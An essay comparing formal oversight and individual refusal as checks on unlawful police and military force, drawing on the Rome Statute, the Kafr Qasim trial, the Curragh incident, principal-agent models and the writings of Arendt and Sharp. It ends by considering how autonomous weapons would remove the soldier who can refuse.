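# Oversight and Refusal as Checks on Police and Military Force, and What They Imply for Autonomous Weapons and Police Robots

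## The two checks and the law behind them

Every state arms some of its people and authorises them to use force on others. Soldiers and police sometimes abuse that authority, either on their own initiative or because political leaders order them to. Two checks can stop this abuse. Formal oversight is scrutiny and sanction by bodies outside the unit that uses force: courts, legislatures, inspectors, civilian review boards and the press that informs them. Individual refusal is when a soldier or officer openly refuses an order or quietly fails to carry it out. The law relies on both checks. Courts can punish unlawful force, and under international law since the trials after the Second World War, the person holding the weapon has also been expected to refuse some orders. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, would remove that person.

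### An order to fire on a crowd

An invented case shows where each check can act. A large, noisy, unarmed crowd has blocked the main road of a capital city for two days. The president tells the interior minister to clear the road by nightfall, with live ammunition if necessary. The minister calls the national police chief, the chief briefs a commander at the scene, and the commander tells a line of forty officers to load and then fire.

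That order breaks the main international standard on police shooting. Under the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), officers may fire at people only to meet a grave danger, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when milder means would not be enough. When they disperse a peaceful but unlawful assembly, they must avoid force or, if they cannot, keep it to the minimum. Political instability does not justify an exception. The Principles guide national law but are not a treaty, so how a judge could use them depends on the country.

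Oversight before the event consists largely of rules about who may send armed people into the street, and when. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook for lawyers who advise American troops, reprints the main US examples. The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use the Army or the Air Force to enforce the law without authority from the Constitution or Congress. The Insurrection Act supplies such authority, but the president must first order the insurgents to disperse. The Act also lets the president judge whether unrest has made ordinary law enforcement impracticable, which leaves a large gap in oversight if the president is the one misusing the power.

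Oversight during the event is possible only in the hours between the president's call and the commander's order. In that time, a judge could hear an emergency application, legislators could summon the minister, and reporters could show the loaded rifles on live television. Once the commander gives the order, nobody outside the police line can act in time.

The remaining check is oversight after the shooting. The UN Principles require that a detailed report go promptly to the authorities that review police conduct, and that the families of the dead have access to an independent process, including a court. Superior officers are responsible for unlawful shooting that they knew of, or should have known of, and did not try to prevent. This oversight comes too late for the people already shot, and it protects later crowds only if ministers and commanders expect to be investigated themselves.

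Anyone in the chain of command can refuse. The minister can resign, the police chief can demand the order in writing, the commander can report that his officers cannot clear the road tonight, and an officer in the line can leave the safety catch on. The effect of a refusal depends on rank. If the commander refuses, nobody shoots until the chief finds a replacement, but if one of the forty officers refuses, the other thirty-nine can still shoot. Still, the officers in the line have the last chance to prevent the killing, because they act after every earlier safeguard has failed.

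Refusal can also be open or quiet, and US military law can punish open refusal much more heavily. A soldier who openly defies a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer faces up to five years' confinement in peacetime. A soldier who refuses quietly delays, aims wide, reports sick or otherwise fails to carry out the order without saying no. If a prosecutor can prove that the failure was deliberate, it may amount to wilful dereliction of duty, for which the usual maximum is six months' confinement. Intent is hard to prove because a deliberate miss looks much like a bad shot, and a soldier who honestly tries and fails commits no offence. The drawback of quiet refusal is that the commander may never learn that anyone objected, and can send someone else.

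Defection is refusal by whole units or commanders, who stand aside or change sides during a political crisis. It can stop an operation outright. It is also the form of refusal closest to mutiny, which in US law includes joining others in refusing orders with the intent to override lawful military authority. A court-martial may impose death for mutiny.

### Routine abuse and crackdowns

The order to clear the road is an example of a crackdown, meaning force that political leaders order against protesters, opponents or other state institutions. Much unlawful force happens without such an order, as when an officer beats a handcuffed man in the back of a van or a patrol kills a prisoner. These are cases of routine abuse, meaning excessive force, torture or unlawful killing in everyday operations, often without any order from above.

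Oversight and refusal have different weaknesses. When an officer beats someone without being ordered to, there is no order to refuse. A colleague may step in, and some police forces impose a duty to intervene, but otherwise the restraint has to come from outside the unit. In a crackdown, a conscientious officer can refuse the order, but oversight may fail because the leader who gave it may appoint the prosecutors, control the legislature, or be moving against the courts. This suggests relying on oversight for everyday abuse and on refusal in a political emergency. It is a deduction from who holds power in each case, and the historical record could still contradict it.

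Some cases of routine abuse also involve an order that a soldier could refuse. In August 2008, in the Palestinian town of Ni'lin, an Israeli soldier shot a handcuffed and blindfolded protester in the foot with a rubber bullet at an officer's direction. No political leader was involved, so this was routine abuse. According to JURIST's *Israel high court orders stronger penalty in prisoner abuse case* (2009), Israel's Supreme Court held that the soldier should have refused the order and that a charge of conduct unbecoming a soldier was too light.

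### When an order is no excuse

The law encourages refusal mostly by limiting the superior-orders defence, a defendant's plea that he acted because a superior told him to. Soldiers have more reason to refuse an order if they are less likely to be excused for obeying it.

The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the surviving Nazi leaders, ruled out superior orders as a defence and allowed judges to consider them only as grounds for a lighter sentence. The judges put it a little differently, writing in the passage reproduced by Mazal Library that the true test is "whether moral choice was in fact possible". In 1950 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, included this test in Nuremberg Principle IV, under which a person who acts on the order of a government or a superior remains responsible under international law, provided that a moral choice was in fact possible.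 Antonio Cassese, in *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law*, notes that the UN General Assembly never formally adopted the Commission's text, although lawyers now widely regard the Nuremberg principles as customary law.

Principle IV depends on whether a soldier was free to choose and doesn't address what he knew. It can therefore help a soldier who obeyed with a pistol at his head, but not one who honestly thought the order was lawful. Vallini (2026), in *Guidance orders, coercive orders*, separates the two situations. A coercive order works through fear and belongs with the ordinary defence of duress. With a guidance order, the subordinate trusts the superior and so makes a mistake about the facts or the law. On Vallini's account, neither kind of order ever justifies the crime, though either may sometimes excuse the person who commits it.

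Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), deals with the trusting soldier. Its text appears in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*. The plea succeeds only if all of these hold:

- the defendant had a legal obligation to obey;
- he did not know that the order was unlawful;
- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity count as manifestly unlawful in every case, which in practice leaves the plea for war crimes.

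Article 33 was a compromise between two camps of delegations, which Fin-Jasper Langmack, a lawyer at the German foreign ministry, describes in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*. One camp held that an order to commit an international crime could never bind anyone. The other, led by the United States, wanted a defence for soldiers who have to obey quickly and cannot always tell what is legal. Lawyers still disagree about the result. The Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein defended the "no defence" position until his death, as Articles of War's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024) records, while Vallini regards Article 33 as the mature form of a defence that allows for instinctive obedience.

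ICC judges first considered the article when they convicted Al Hassan, who had served the armed group Ansar Dine in Timbuktu. They read it narrowly, holding that a person who commits a war crime may plead orders but a person who merely assists may not, and that nobody may do so if the war crime is also a crime against humanity. Langmack objects that someone who organises transport from a distant command post has a harder time seeing what an order is for than the soldier who pulls the trigger, yet under this reading only the soldier can use the defence.

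National rules differ too. In the United States, Rule 916(d) of the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for military trials, allows the defence unless the accused knew that the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Australia's statute is similar, and Australian soldiers must also seek clarification of an ambiguous order, according to Walker-Munro in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*. Germany gives soldiers more room to refuse. According to Grimal and Pollard in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, German practice requires an order to respect human dignity and be useful to the service.

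For police, and for soldiers doing police work, the UN Principles cover both obeying and refusing unlawful orders. Under Principle 26, obedience is no defence for officers who knew that an order to use force, resulting in death or serious injury, was manifestly unlawful and who had a reasonable opportunity to refuse it. The word "knew" makes this more lenient than Article 33, because an officer who failed to notice that an order was manifestly unlawful may still have a defence. Under Principle 25, which has no counterpart in Article 33, governments must not impose criminal or disciplinary sanctions on officers who, in compliance with the Principles, refuse an order to use force or report such force by others.

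### Kafr Qasim and the black flag

The best-known account of what "manifestly" means comes from an Israeli military court. On 29 October 1956, hours before Israel attacked Egypt in the Sinai, Colonel Issachar Shadmi moved the start of the nightly curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border from nine o'clock to five. According to the online encyclopedia Palquest, a border police sergeant told the mayor of Kafr Qasim about the change at half past four, when hundreds of villagers were still out at work. Major Shmuel Melinki of the border police testified that he had asked Shadmi about civilians who came home unaware of the curfew. In the reply quoted in Bilsky's *Kufr Qassem*, Shadmi said he wanted no sentiment and no arrests, and added an Arabic blessing for the dead.

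Melinki told his officers to shoot to kill. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Bad apple’ narrative still rotten 57 years after Kafr Qasim Massacre*, only one of the eight, Lieutenant Gabriel Dahan, carried out the order. His platoon stood at the entrance to Kafr Qasim and killed 49 people, including women and children. The journalist Uri Avnery told Web of Stories that commanders in the other villages realised the farmers had not heard about the curfew and escorted them home, though he was repeating what others had told him. It is rare to see the same order, given to several units on one evening, produce such different results. The difference lay in the officers, since no outside body intervened in any of the villages.

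Eleven border policemen, including Dahan and Melinki, stood trial for the killings, and the court convicted eight. Judge Benjamin Halevi rejected their plea that they had followed orders. He wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying over it as a warning. Its illegality "pierces the eye and revolts the heart", and nobody needs legal training to see it. The duty to obey still applies to orders that are not manifestly unlawful. The sentences ran from seven to seventeen years, as Time's *Israel Day of Atonement* reported in 1958, and Halevi said he had stopped short of life imprisonment mainly because none of the eight had initiated the order.

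The lower-ranking men imprisoned for failing to refuse had their sentences reduced and were later pardoned. JTA's *Israel Court of Appeals Confirms Guilt of Kfar Kassem Commanders* reports that Melinki's sentence was cut from seventeen years to fourteen and Dahan's from fifteen to ten. Bilsky writes that after the pardons the men were promoted within the defence establishment. Colonel Shadmi, their superior, was tried separately. According to JTA's *Military Court Acquits Commander in Kafr Kassem Killings*, the judges acquitted him of murder but found that he had exceeded his authority in issuing the curfew order. They fined him less than half of one American cent and recommended that he keep his post.

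### Two orders at sea

Halevi's test deliberately leaves out a great deal. Two orders from the recent American campaign against boats that allegedly carried drugs show how much. Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law*, counts at least 35 strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific in 2025. The first strike left two survivors. In November 2025, CNN and the *Washington Post* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the military to kill everyone. Maurer, a former military lawyer, treated the report as unconfirmed and did not know whether the admiral in charge had taken any such order as authority to fire a second missile.

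The first case is an order to fire that second missile at shipwrecked men. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual uses firing on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order, which service members must refuse. The men threaten nobody, the prohibition is old and simple, and no fact about the tactical situation could make the order legal.

Maurer reports that most expert commentators think the boat strikes are illegal. But a drone operator ordered to fire the first missile at the boat sees an instruction that has come down the proper chain of command, concerns a military mission and does not infringe the operator's own rights. An ordinary service member could easily misjudge whether the order exceeds the president's constitutional powers, breaks the federal murder statutes or conflicts with a treaty. If a court later ruled the strikes unlawful, the operator could still plead that he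 was following orders, unless he had known the order was unlawful.

The crowd in the capital can move from one category to the other in a minute. As long as everyone can see that the people in the road are peaceful, an order to shoot them is about as clearly unlawful as the order to kill the shipwrecked. But suppose people throw a few bottles and the commander shouts that there is a gunman behind the banner. The UN Principles permit officers to fire on someone who poses an imminent threat to life if nothing less would stop the threat. An officer at the far end of the line cannot see behind the banner, so even if the commander is lying and the order is just as unlawful as before, it no longer looks unlawful to that officer.

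### What refusal can cost

A soldier who doubts an order is also at a legal disadvantage, because under the Manual for Courts-Martial a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and the subordinate disobeys it "at the subordinate's peril". The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A military judge decides at trial whether the order was lawful. The table shows how US law treats each choice after that ruling.

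| The judge's ruling on the order | Soldier who obeyed | Soldier who refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No crime | Up to five years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge; in time of war, up to death |
| Unlawful, but not obviously so | Excused, unless he knew | Not guilty of disobeying a lawful command |
| Obviously unlawful | Liable for the crime he carried out | Not guilty of disobeying a lawful command |

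A soldier who is unsure whether an order is lawful, and who thinks only of his own liability, will obey it. Obeying puts him at legal risk only if the order is obviously unlawful or he knows it is unlawful, while refusing puts him at risk whenever the order might turn out to be lawful.

Conscience, religion and personal philosophy, however sincere, do not excuse a soldier who disobeys an otherwise lawful order. In *United States v. New* (2001), a military appeals court considered an order that a soldier wear a United Nations beret and insignia, and the presumption that orders are lawful held. UCMJ Defense's *What to Know About Obeying an Unlawful Military Order* lists the case among those on the presumption.

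Lawyers disagree about whether Congress could make the choice easier. Eugene Fidell, an editor of the Orders Project's handbook, wrote in 2020 that the law was probably as clear as military operations allow, and that a soldier in serious doubt should get legal advice unless the order demanded immediate action. An order to fire usually demands immediate action. Maurer wants a statute that defines an unlawful order and makes it an offence to issue one or fail to disobey one. The definition would help an officer who has time to read it. A soldier who had to act immediately would still have to guess whether the order was lawful, and the new offence would add a penalty for wrongly obeying.

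A police officer whose government honoured Principle 25 would run less risk in refusing an order, but it protects only refusals that comply with the Principles. An officer who lowers his rifle because he wrongly believes that the commander invented the gunman cannot count on that protection.

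## The case for relying on courts, legislatures and public scrutiny

Supporters of formal oversight prefer that soldiers not have to guess whether an order is lawful. They think soldiers and police should obey a lawful government, while judges, legislators and inspectors decide what is lawful and punish those who abuse force. They accept that a soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, but they do not think a society can rely on such refusals for its protection.

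James Madison made the general argument in *Federalist 51* (1788), while defending the draft US Constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote. Officials are no better than other people, so a constitution has to work even when they behave badly. Madison explained that a government must first be able to control the governed, and that its founders must then "oblige it to control itself" (reprinted in the Bill of Rights Institute's *Federalist No. 51*). He saw elections as the main way to do this, but wrote that experience had taught people to add "auxiliary precautions", meaning arrangements that let one part of the government restrain another.

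Madison was writing about branches of government, but his reasoning also applies to soldiers, because nobody knows in advance whether a particular officer will object to a wicked order. *Virtues and Vices of Military Obedience*, the first chapter of Mark Osiel's book *Obeying Orders*, describes a more pessimistic school of thought, which holds that officers left to themselves will never give humanitarian concerns enough weight, so civilian society has to impose its norms on them.

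### Obedience and the right to be wrong

A society that raises an army against foreign enemies then has to worry about the army itself, a problem the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the civil-military problématique. No Left Turns' *Huntington’s The Soldier and the State at Fifty* (2007) explains the term as the fear that an "institution of violence" will turn on the society that created it. Feaver's article *The Civil-military Problematique* describes the aim as a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only what they authorise.

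In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington proposed making officers into professionals. Under what he called objective control, civilians leave officers fairly free to decide technical military matters, and officers in return stay out of politics and carry out civilian decisions. *Democracy at Arms* (Owens, 2007) describes this as an institutional theory, one about how political actors interact within a particular set of government institutions.

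Huntington wrote that the military ethic "exalts obedience as the highest virtue of military men". In a passage quoted in a Boston Review essay on soldiers' moral agency, he argued that an army functions only if each level can command the "instantaneous and loyal" obedience of the level below. A soldier who receives a legal order from an authorised superior "does not substitute his own views; he obeys instantly".

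Huntington thought an officer could disobey an order if the statesman giving it knew it was illegal. If the two disagreed about the law, the officer should accept the courts' ruling. He should decide for himself only if there was no time for a ruling or if the courts' own authority was in dispute, and even then he should give the statesman's opinion considerable weight.

Huntington left much less room for private morality. Cohn, Margulies and Robinson (2019), in *What Discord Follows*, retell his story of a German officer in the Second World War who believed that his government was wrong but that his profession required him to obey it. Unable to live with either obeying or disobeying, he walked into Polish machine-gun fire. The story is awkward for Huntington's position because the officer's death did nothing to restrain the government he objected to.

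Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) argues on more democratic grounds that elected civilians have a "right to be wrong". Generals may know better than ministers how many people would die in a campaign, but they have no special knowledge of whether its aim justifies those deaths. Voters chose the ministers to judge that, and can remove them if they judge badly. An army that carried out only the policies it thought sensible would take that choice away from the voters. The argument does not extend to criminal orders.

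A blogger at the American site Outside the Beltway argues more bluntly that officers have no right to replace an elected president's judgement of what is good for democracy with their own. The blogger was replying to a claim that military leaders could be obliged to refuse a president's order to police American cities, and accepts that the order might well be illegal and that senior government lawyers might advise that it is.

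### Working, shirking and getting caught

Huntington expected professionalism to keep officers obedient. Feaver doubted that it was enough, and treated obedience as something civilians have to secure by supervision. He borrowed the principal-agent model from economics, where it describes an employer (the principal) who cannot see everything an employee (the agent) does. A simplified version has four steps:

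1. Civilian leaders give an order and choose how closely to monitor the soldiers who carry it out. Close monitoring, through inspectors, detailed reports and hearings, costs time and money.
2. The soldiers choose whether to work or shirk. Working means doing the job as the civilians would want it done if they could see everything. Shirking means doing it in some other way, and need not involve laziness. A general who leaks documents to sink a policy is shirking, and so is a patrol that beats prisoners against instructions.
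3. If the soldiers shirk, the civilians may find out. Closer monitoring makes this more likely.
4. If the civilians find out, they choose whether to punish. Punishment can be costly for them too, especially if the offender is a popular general.

The soldiers consider steps 3 and 4 before they choose at step 2. Let *G* be what they gain by shirking, *d* the chance of discovery, *p* the chance that discovery leads to punishment, and *L* what they would lose if punished. If they care only about these things, they shirk when *G* is greater than *d* × *p* × *L*. If an inspectorate's findings never lead to a penalty, *p* is zero, and the inspectorate deters nobody, however good it is at discovering shirking.

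Feaver used the model to explain why American officers resisted civilian policy more in the 1990s than during the Cold War. He argued that this was partly because they did not expect President Clinton, whose standing with the military was weak, to punish them.

The same reasoning applies to a police officer deciding whether to hit a handcuffed man. Suppose, using invented figures, that complaints offices and inspectors record 30% of abuses, investigators uphold 10% of the recorded cases, and the penalty is 30 days' pay. The expected penalty for one abuse is 0.30 × 0.10 × 30, or 0.9 days' pay, so an officer who thinks a forced confession is worth two days' pay will hit the man. If investigators uphold 50% of recorded cases instead, the expected penalty rises to 4.5 days' pay, which is enough to deter him.

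The table compares that reform with some others.

| Reform | Abuses recorded | Recorded cases upheld | Penalty (days' pay) | Expected cost (days' pay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 30 | 0.9 |
| Double the penalty | 30% | 10% | 60 | 1.8 |
| Record every abuse | 100% | 10% | 30 | 3.0 |
| Uphold half of recorded cases | 30% | 50% | 30 | 4.5 |
| Record every abuse and uphold half | 100% | 50% | 30 | 15.0 |

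To reach 4.5 days by raising the penalty alone, a police force would have to fine each of the few officers it caught 150 days' pay. Investigators might then uphold even fewer cases, because they would be reluctant to ruin a colleague over a single blow.

Wrongful findings also weaken deterrence, which depends on how much more an officer expects to lose by committing an abuse than by behaving properly. Suppose investigators wrongly impose the 30-day penalty after 2% of lawful arrests. An officer who behaves properly then expects to lose 0.6 days' pay per lawful arrest, and in the unreformed system the deterrent falls from 0.9 days' pay to 0.3. Fair hearings therefore make oversight more effective as well as protecting officers.

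The arithmetic does not show whether real officers respond to oversight in this way, and an officer who has lost his temper may not weigh the odds at all. It appeals to supporters of oversight because a legislature can change each of these figures, for example by funding investigators or by having complaints handled outside the officer's own station. It is less clear what law would reliably produce officers with the courage to refuse.

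### The officers who would not go north

Many supporters of oversight are wary of refusal even as an extra safeguard, partly because the person refusing usually knows so little. The officer who could not see behind the protesters' banner, for example, had also not read the minister's intelligence reports. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (1941) made allowance for such limited knowledge in a case where a jury could have found that a soldier had received an illegal order. The judges wrote that even in peacetime a soldier "is not expected to argue points of law with his superior officers".

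They also worry that people's consciences are selective. The Curragh incident of March 1914 is an example. H. H. Asquith's Liberal government was trying to pass a Home Rule Bill, which would give Ireland its own parliament in Dublin. Unionists in the northern province of Ulster rejected it and had raised a volunteer force of about 100,000 men. The government decided to send troops to protect arms depots in the north, and on 20 March General Sir Arthur Paget, the commander in Ireland, briefed his senior officers.

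According to History Ireland's *Countdown to 2016*, Paget told officers that operations against Ulster were imminent. Those with homes in Ulster could "disappear" until the operations were over, without damage to their careers, but others who were unwilling to go could expect dismissal. Of the 70 officers consulted, 57 chose dismissal. The record of parliamentary debates, Hansard (1914), includes Paget's telegram to London, which reported that their brigadier and 57 officers "prefer to accept dismissal if ordered North".

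Nobody had disobeyed an order. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard's *General Sir Arthur Paget*, the government never ordered this cavalry brigade to move, and the troops it did order to the depots went. The brigadier, Hubert Gough, maintained that he had only done as he was told. In a 1919 interview quoted in the World Socialist Movement's *Parliament and the Army*, he said he had been ordered to choose between leaving the army and fighting Ulster, and had done so.

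Gough, a brigadier, then obtained a written promise about how the army would treat a law that Parliament was still debating, which was more serious for the government. Colonel Seely, the Secretary of State for War, summoned him to London and added two paragraphs to a letter that the Cabinet had approved for him, assuring him that the government did not intend to use the army to crush political opposition to Home Rule. Gough asked Sir John French, the head of the army, whether this meant that he would never have to order his brigade to force Home Rule on Ulster, and French wrote on the document, "I should read it so."

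Asquith disowned the paragraphs in the Commons on 25 March. He said that if officers could demand assurances about future orders, the government and the House would be "at the mercy of the Military and Navy". Two days later he read out a new Army Order, which appears in Hansard. It barred superiors from asking soldiers what they would do in hypothetical situations, and soldiers from asking for assurances about future orders. Soldiers had to obey all lawful commands to protect life and property or to support the civil authorities. Seely and French resigned.

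Each side of British politics hoped soldiers would refuse certain orders. The Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, saw class bias in the affair. Century Ireland's *Asquith pledges to dismiss any soldier who disobeys orders* reports him saying that these officers were prepared to shoot strikers but would not do their duty in Ulster. Another MP asked whether officers with conscientious objections had also been free to disappear when the government called out troops in the railway strike of 1911. The minister replied, "Not to my knowledge", according to Hansard, which also records that the same MP had asked a day earlier about publications that urged soldiers to refuse strike duty.

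One Unionist MP, Captain Morrison-Bell, was proud of the officers' partiality. *In the Commons Resignations & Army Order*, a newspaper report of the debate, records him telling the House that if officers had to choose between being an officer and being a gentleman, they would choose to be a gentleman, whom he defined as someone "prepared to stick to his pals, to his convictions, and to his word". Loyalty to pals also keeps police officers quiet about a colleague's violence.

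Arthur Balfour, a former Conservative prime minister, gave the best defence of the officers. He argued that some political questions are so grave that soldiers as well as civilians have to ask whether the ordinary duty to obey still holds. He recalled the British officers who had not wanted to enforce the law on the American colonies. When the MP John Ward objected that few people could vote then, Balfour replied that he did not see what difference that made. On Feaver's view it matters a great deal, because a soldier who defies an unelected government does not overrule any voters. Britain in 1914 was only partly democratic, since women could not vote in parliamentary elections, but Gough's officers were still threatening to withhold force from a government that depended on an elected House of Commons.

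Gough had a better case than Asquith acknowledged. He had offered to keep order and protect property, and objected only to the "initiation" of military operations against Ulster, which he thought would fall outside the lawful orders he had to obey. Seely largely agreed, telling the Commons that nobody expected soldiers to shoot people who had shot no one in order to make others submit to a law. If the government had been planning such an attack, which ministers denied, Gough would have been refusing to take part in a crackdown. But three days after his first letter, he wrote again to ask whether the army might have to enforce Home Rule on Ulster in the name of law and order. He was now bargaining, backed by his cavalry brigade, over whether an Act of Parliament would apply. Elsewhere, some officers who began by defying a government later overthrew it.

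### When the overseer gives the order

Asquith was an elected prime minister defending Parliament's authority over the army, whereas the president who wants the capital's road cleared by nightfall gives an unlawful order from the top of the system that is supposed to supervise the police. Such orders are the main difficulty with relying on oversight. In Feaver's model, the police who fire on the crowd are "working" because they are doing what their principal, the president, wants, and the officer who does not fire is "shirking". If the president monitors the police more closely and punishes disobedience more reliably, he makes the killing more likely.

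Madison's answer was to avoid having a single overseer. He wrote that the main protection against one branch gathering all the power was to give the people who run each branch the constitutional means and "personal motives" to resist the others. Legislators who care little about the crowd may still care about a president who ignores them. A judge whom the president cannot dismiss may forbid the shooting, and a prosecutor whom he did not appoint may later charge the people who carried it out. The police then have several principals, and the president cannot promise that the others will leave them unpunished. But a leader who can grant pardons comes close to being able to make that promise, and the men convicted over Kafr Qasim did receive pardons.

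Huntington disliked this arrangement. He argued in *Civilian Control and the Constitution* that the US Constitution, which its framers designed to secure civilian control as the eighteenth century understood it, obstructs civilian control in the twentieth. He thought a general who answers to both a president and a Congress can play one against the other and gets drawn into politics. Dividing authority over the army makes it harder for a president to misuse it, but also harder for an honest president to control it.

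Madison's answer also depends on different people controlling each branch, and even independent judges have no troops. If a court forbids the shooting and the president repeats the order, the police commander must choose which to obey. Huntington wanted the courts to spare officers that choice, but where the courts' authority was in dispute, he too left the officer to study the law and decide for himself.

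## The case for relying on people who refuse

Even a president who has the courts on his side, or ignores them, cannot clear the road himself. He needs the minister, the police chief, the commander and at least some of the forty officers in the line. People who rely on refusal start from this dependence. They think courts and legislatures are useful while they last, but that the final protection against a murderous order is that somebody else has to carry it out.

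### Borrowed eyes and hands

Étienne de La Boétie set out the argument in about 1550, when he was a law student. His *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* asks why a million people obey one man who is often feebler than any of them. La Boétie pointed out that the tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body, and gets from his subjects whatever else he uses to watch and beat them. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he wrote, in Harry Kurz's 1942 translation. He argued that nobody has to attack the tyrant, because once people stop supporting him he will fall under his own weight, like a giant statue without its pedestal.

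La Boétie knew that people rarely took this advice. He partly blamed habit, since people born under a tyrant think his rule is natural, but he also blamed profit. Five or six favourites share the tyrant's plunder, six hundred people profit under them, and those six hundred find posts for six thousand more in the provinces and the treasury. Eventually almost as many people gain from tyranny as would gain from liberty. He thought these chains of favours protected a tyrant better than guards did, and remarked that more Roman emperors had been killed by their own archers than saved by their guards. This is a problem for his advice, because the people whose refusal would hurt the tyrant most are also the ones who profit most from his rule.

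Nearly two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* that because the governed are always stronger than the few who govern them, "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, against their wishes, but he had to lead his soldiers "like men, by their opinion".

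Hume used "opinion" to mean people's beliefs that the government benefits them, that the ruler has a right to rule, and that property rights deserve respect. He argued that soldiers' obedience depends on opinion even when they obey for pay or out of fear. In his view, a man looks for rewards only from someone whose authority is already established, or at least expected. A tyrant can physically harm few people by himself, so anyone who fears him is afraid of the people who would obey him, and his power rests on the "presumed opinion of others".

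That last phrase explains a good deal about the police line. An officer who despises the president may still shoot because he assumes the man beside him would arrest him for refusing. If all forty officers assume this, they may all obey a president none of them supports. Hume did not advocate refusal, and he ended the essay by urging his readers to cherish their ancient form of government.

### The groups a ruler depends on

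The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into an inventory. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, lists six sources of a ruler's power:

- authority, meaning that people accept his right to command;
- the number of people who obey and help him;
- their skills and knowledge;
- habits and beliefs that favour obedience;
- property, money, transport and communications;
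- sanctions, meaning the punishments he can inflict.

To clear the road, the president needs drivers to bring the officers, technicians to run the radios and a storekeeper to issue the ammunition. A ruler can use sanctions to force people to supply everything else, but Sharp argues that sanctions also depend on people, because police and soldiers have to inflict them and may become lax about it or mutiny.

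Sharp wrote that to have much effect, refusal must be widespread and continue through the punishment that follows, and that a united ruling group can deal one by one with people who have no organisation of their own. He therefore looked for counterweights outside the government, unlike Madison, and cared about religious bodies, occupational groups, towns and other institutions that can act without the ruler's permission. An officer who refuses with the support of his union and home town is in a much better position than one who refuses alone.

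### Arendt and the push button

Hannah Arendt, a German-born political theorist who worked in the United States, gave the argument its best-known modern form. In *On Violence*, Arendt (1969) distinguishes power from violence, which people often confuse. Power is a group's ability to act together, and it lasts only as long as the group does. Violence depends on implements, such as guns, which a few people can use against many, up to a point.

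Governments have always been far better armed than their citizens, but Arendt wrote that this advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey and are willing to use their weapons. When they stop, the weapons may pass to the rebels, as they did within hours in the Hungarian revolution. Her other example is Charles de Gaulle, the French president, who travelled to Germany during the unrest of 1968 to see his generals. In her view he went to ask for their support, which he would not have needed to do if commands had been enough, and he had to make concessions to get it.

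Arendt was less hopeful than Sharp about what unarmed people can achieve. Sharp denied that the side with the greater capacity for violence necessarily wins. Arendt thought violence could always destroy power in a direct clash, and that if Gandhi had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British, the result would have been a massacre. They disagree less than it seems, because Arendt's prediction assumes that Stalin's and Hitler's men would have fired. Courage protects a crowd facing loaded rifles only if it affects the people holding them.

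Arendt thought only robot soldiers could free a ruler from this dependence. No government had ever rested on violence alone, she wrote, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Robot soldiers would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might allow one man with a push button to destroy anyone he pleased. She took the idea from M. W. Thring, who had predicted that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". Thring was wrong about the date, but her reasoning does not depend on it. If a ruler needs his soldiers' support only because he needs soldiers, he no longer needs it once robots can replace them. *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination* (Berkowitz, 2022) applies her remark to artificial intelligence and drones.

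One reply, drawn from Sharp's inventory, is that the man with the button would still need people to build, charge and repair the robots. These people could refuse too, but unlike an officer in the line, who can see the crowd, they would usually have to do so long before anyone gave the order to kill and without knowing who the victims would be.

### What the argument needs

Put together, the four writers support an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

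1. A ruler who wants to use force on many people needs many others to help him.
2. Each of those helpers is able to withhold cooperation, though it may cost him a great deal.
3. A ruler who controls the courts, the legislature and the prosecutors still needs those helpers.
4. So if enough of them refuse, the force fails, even after every formal check has failed.

Supporters of oversight can accept that much. The president's control of the courts makes refusal riskier, because an officer who defies him may be tried by judges he has chosen, but he still needs people to fire the rifles.

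They can also point out that the argument applies equally to good and bad rulers. Gough's cavalry officers in 1914 had the same power over an elected government as the officers in the line have over the president. Numbers can show that refusal can stop an order, but not that people will refuse the right orders.

The argument also barely applies to routine abuse. An officer who commits it needs at most his colleagues' silence, and their silence helps him only if someone outside the unit might act on what they would otherwise report. Crackdowns do require many people, but most of the difficulty is in determining how many refusals would be enough to stop one.

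### Ten people and one order

A calculation with invented figures shows why refusal can look powerful. Suppose an order needs ten people to comply, so that one refusal stops it, and each person independently refuses with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten comply is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The order therefore fails about 65% of the time, even though each person is 90% likely to obey. In general, if *n* people must all comply and each independently refuses with probability *p*, the order fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

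Now suppose the president can replace anyone who refuses, but only once per post, and the replacement is equally likely to refuse. A post stays empty only if both people refuse, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The order then fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, compared with about 65% without replacements.

| Chance that each person refuses | Order fails, no replacements | Order fails, one replacement per post | Order fails, two replacements per post |
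|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 97% | 61% | 24% |

Replacing people who refuse matters less when refusal is common. If three people in ten refuse, the order still fails more often than not, even when every post has a reserve. Finding a replacement also takes time, and a president who wants the road clear by nightfall may not have that time.

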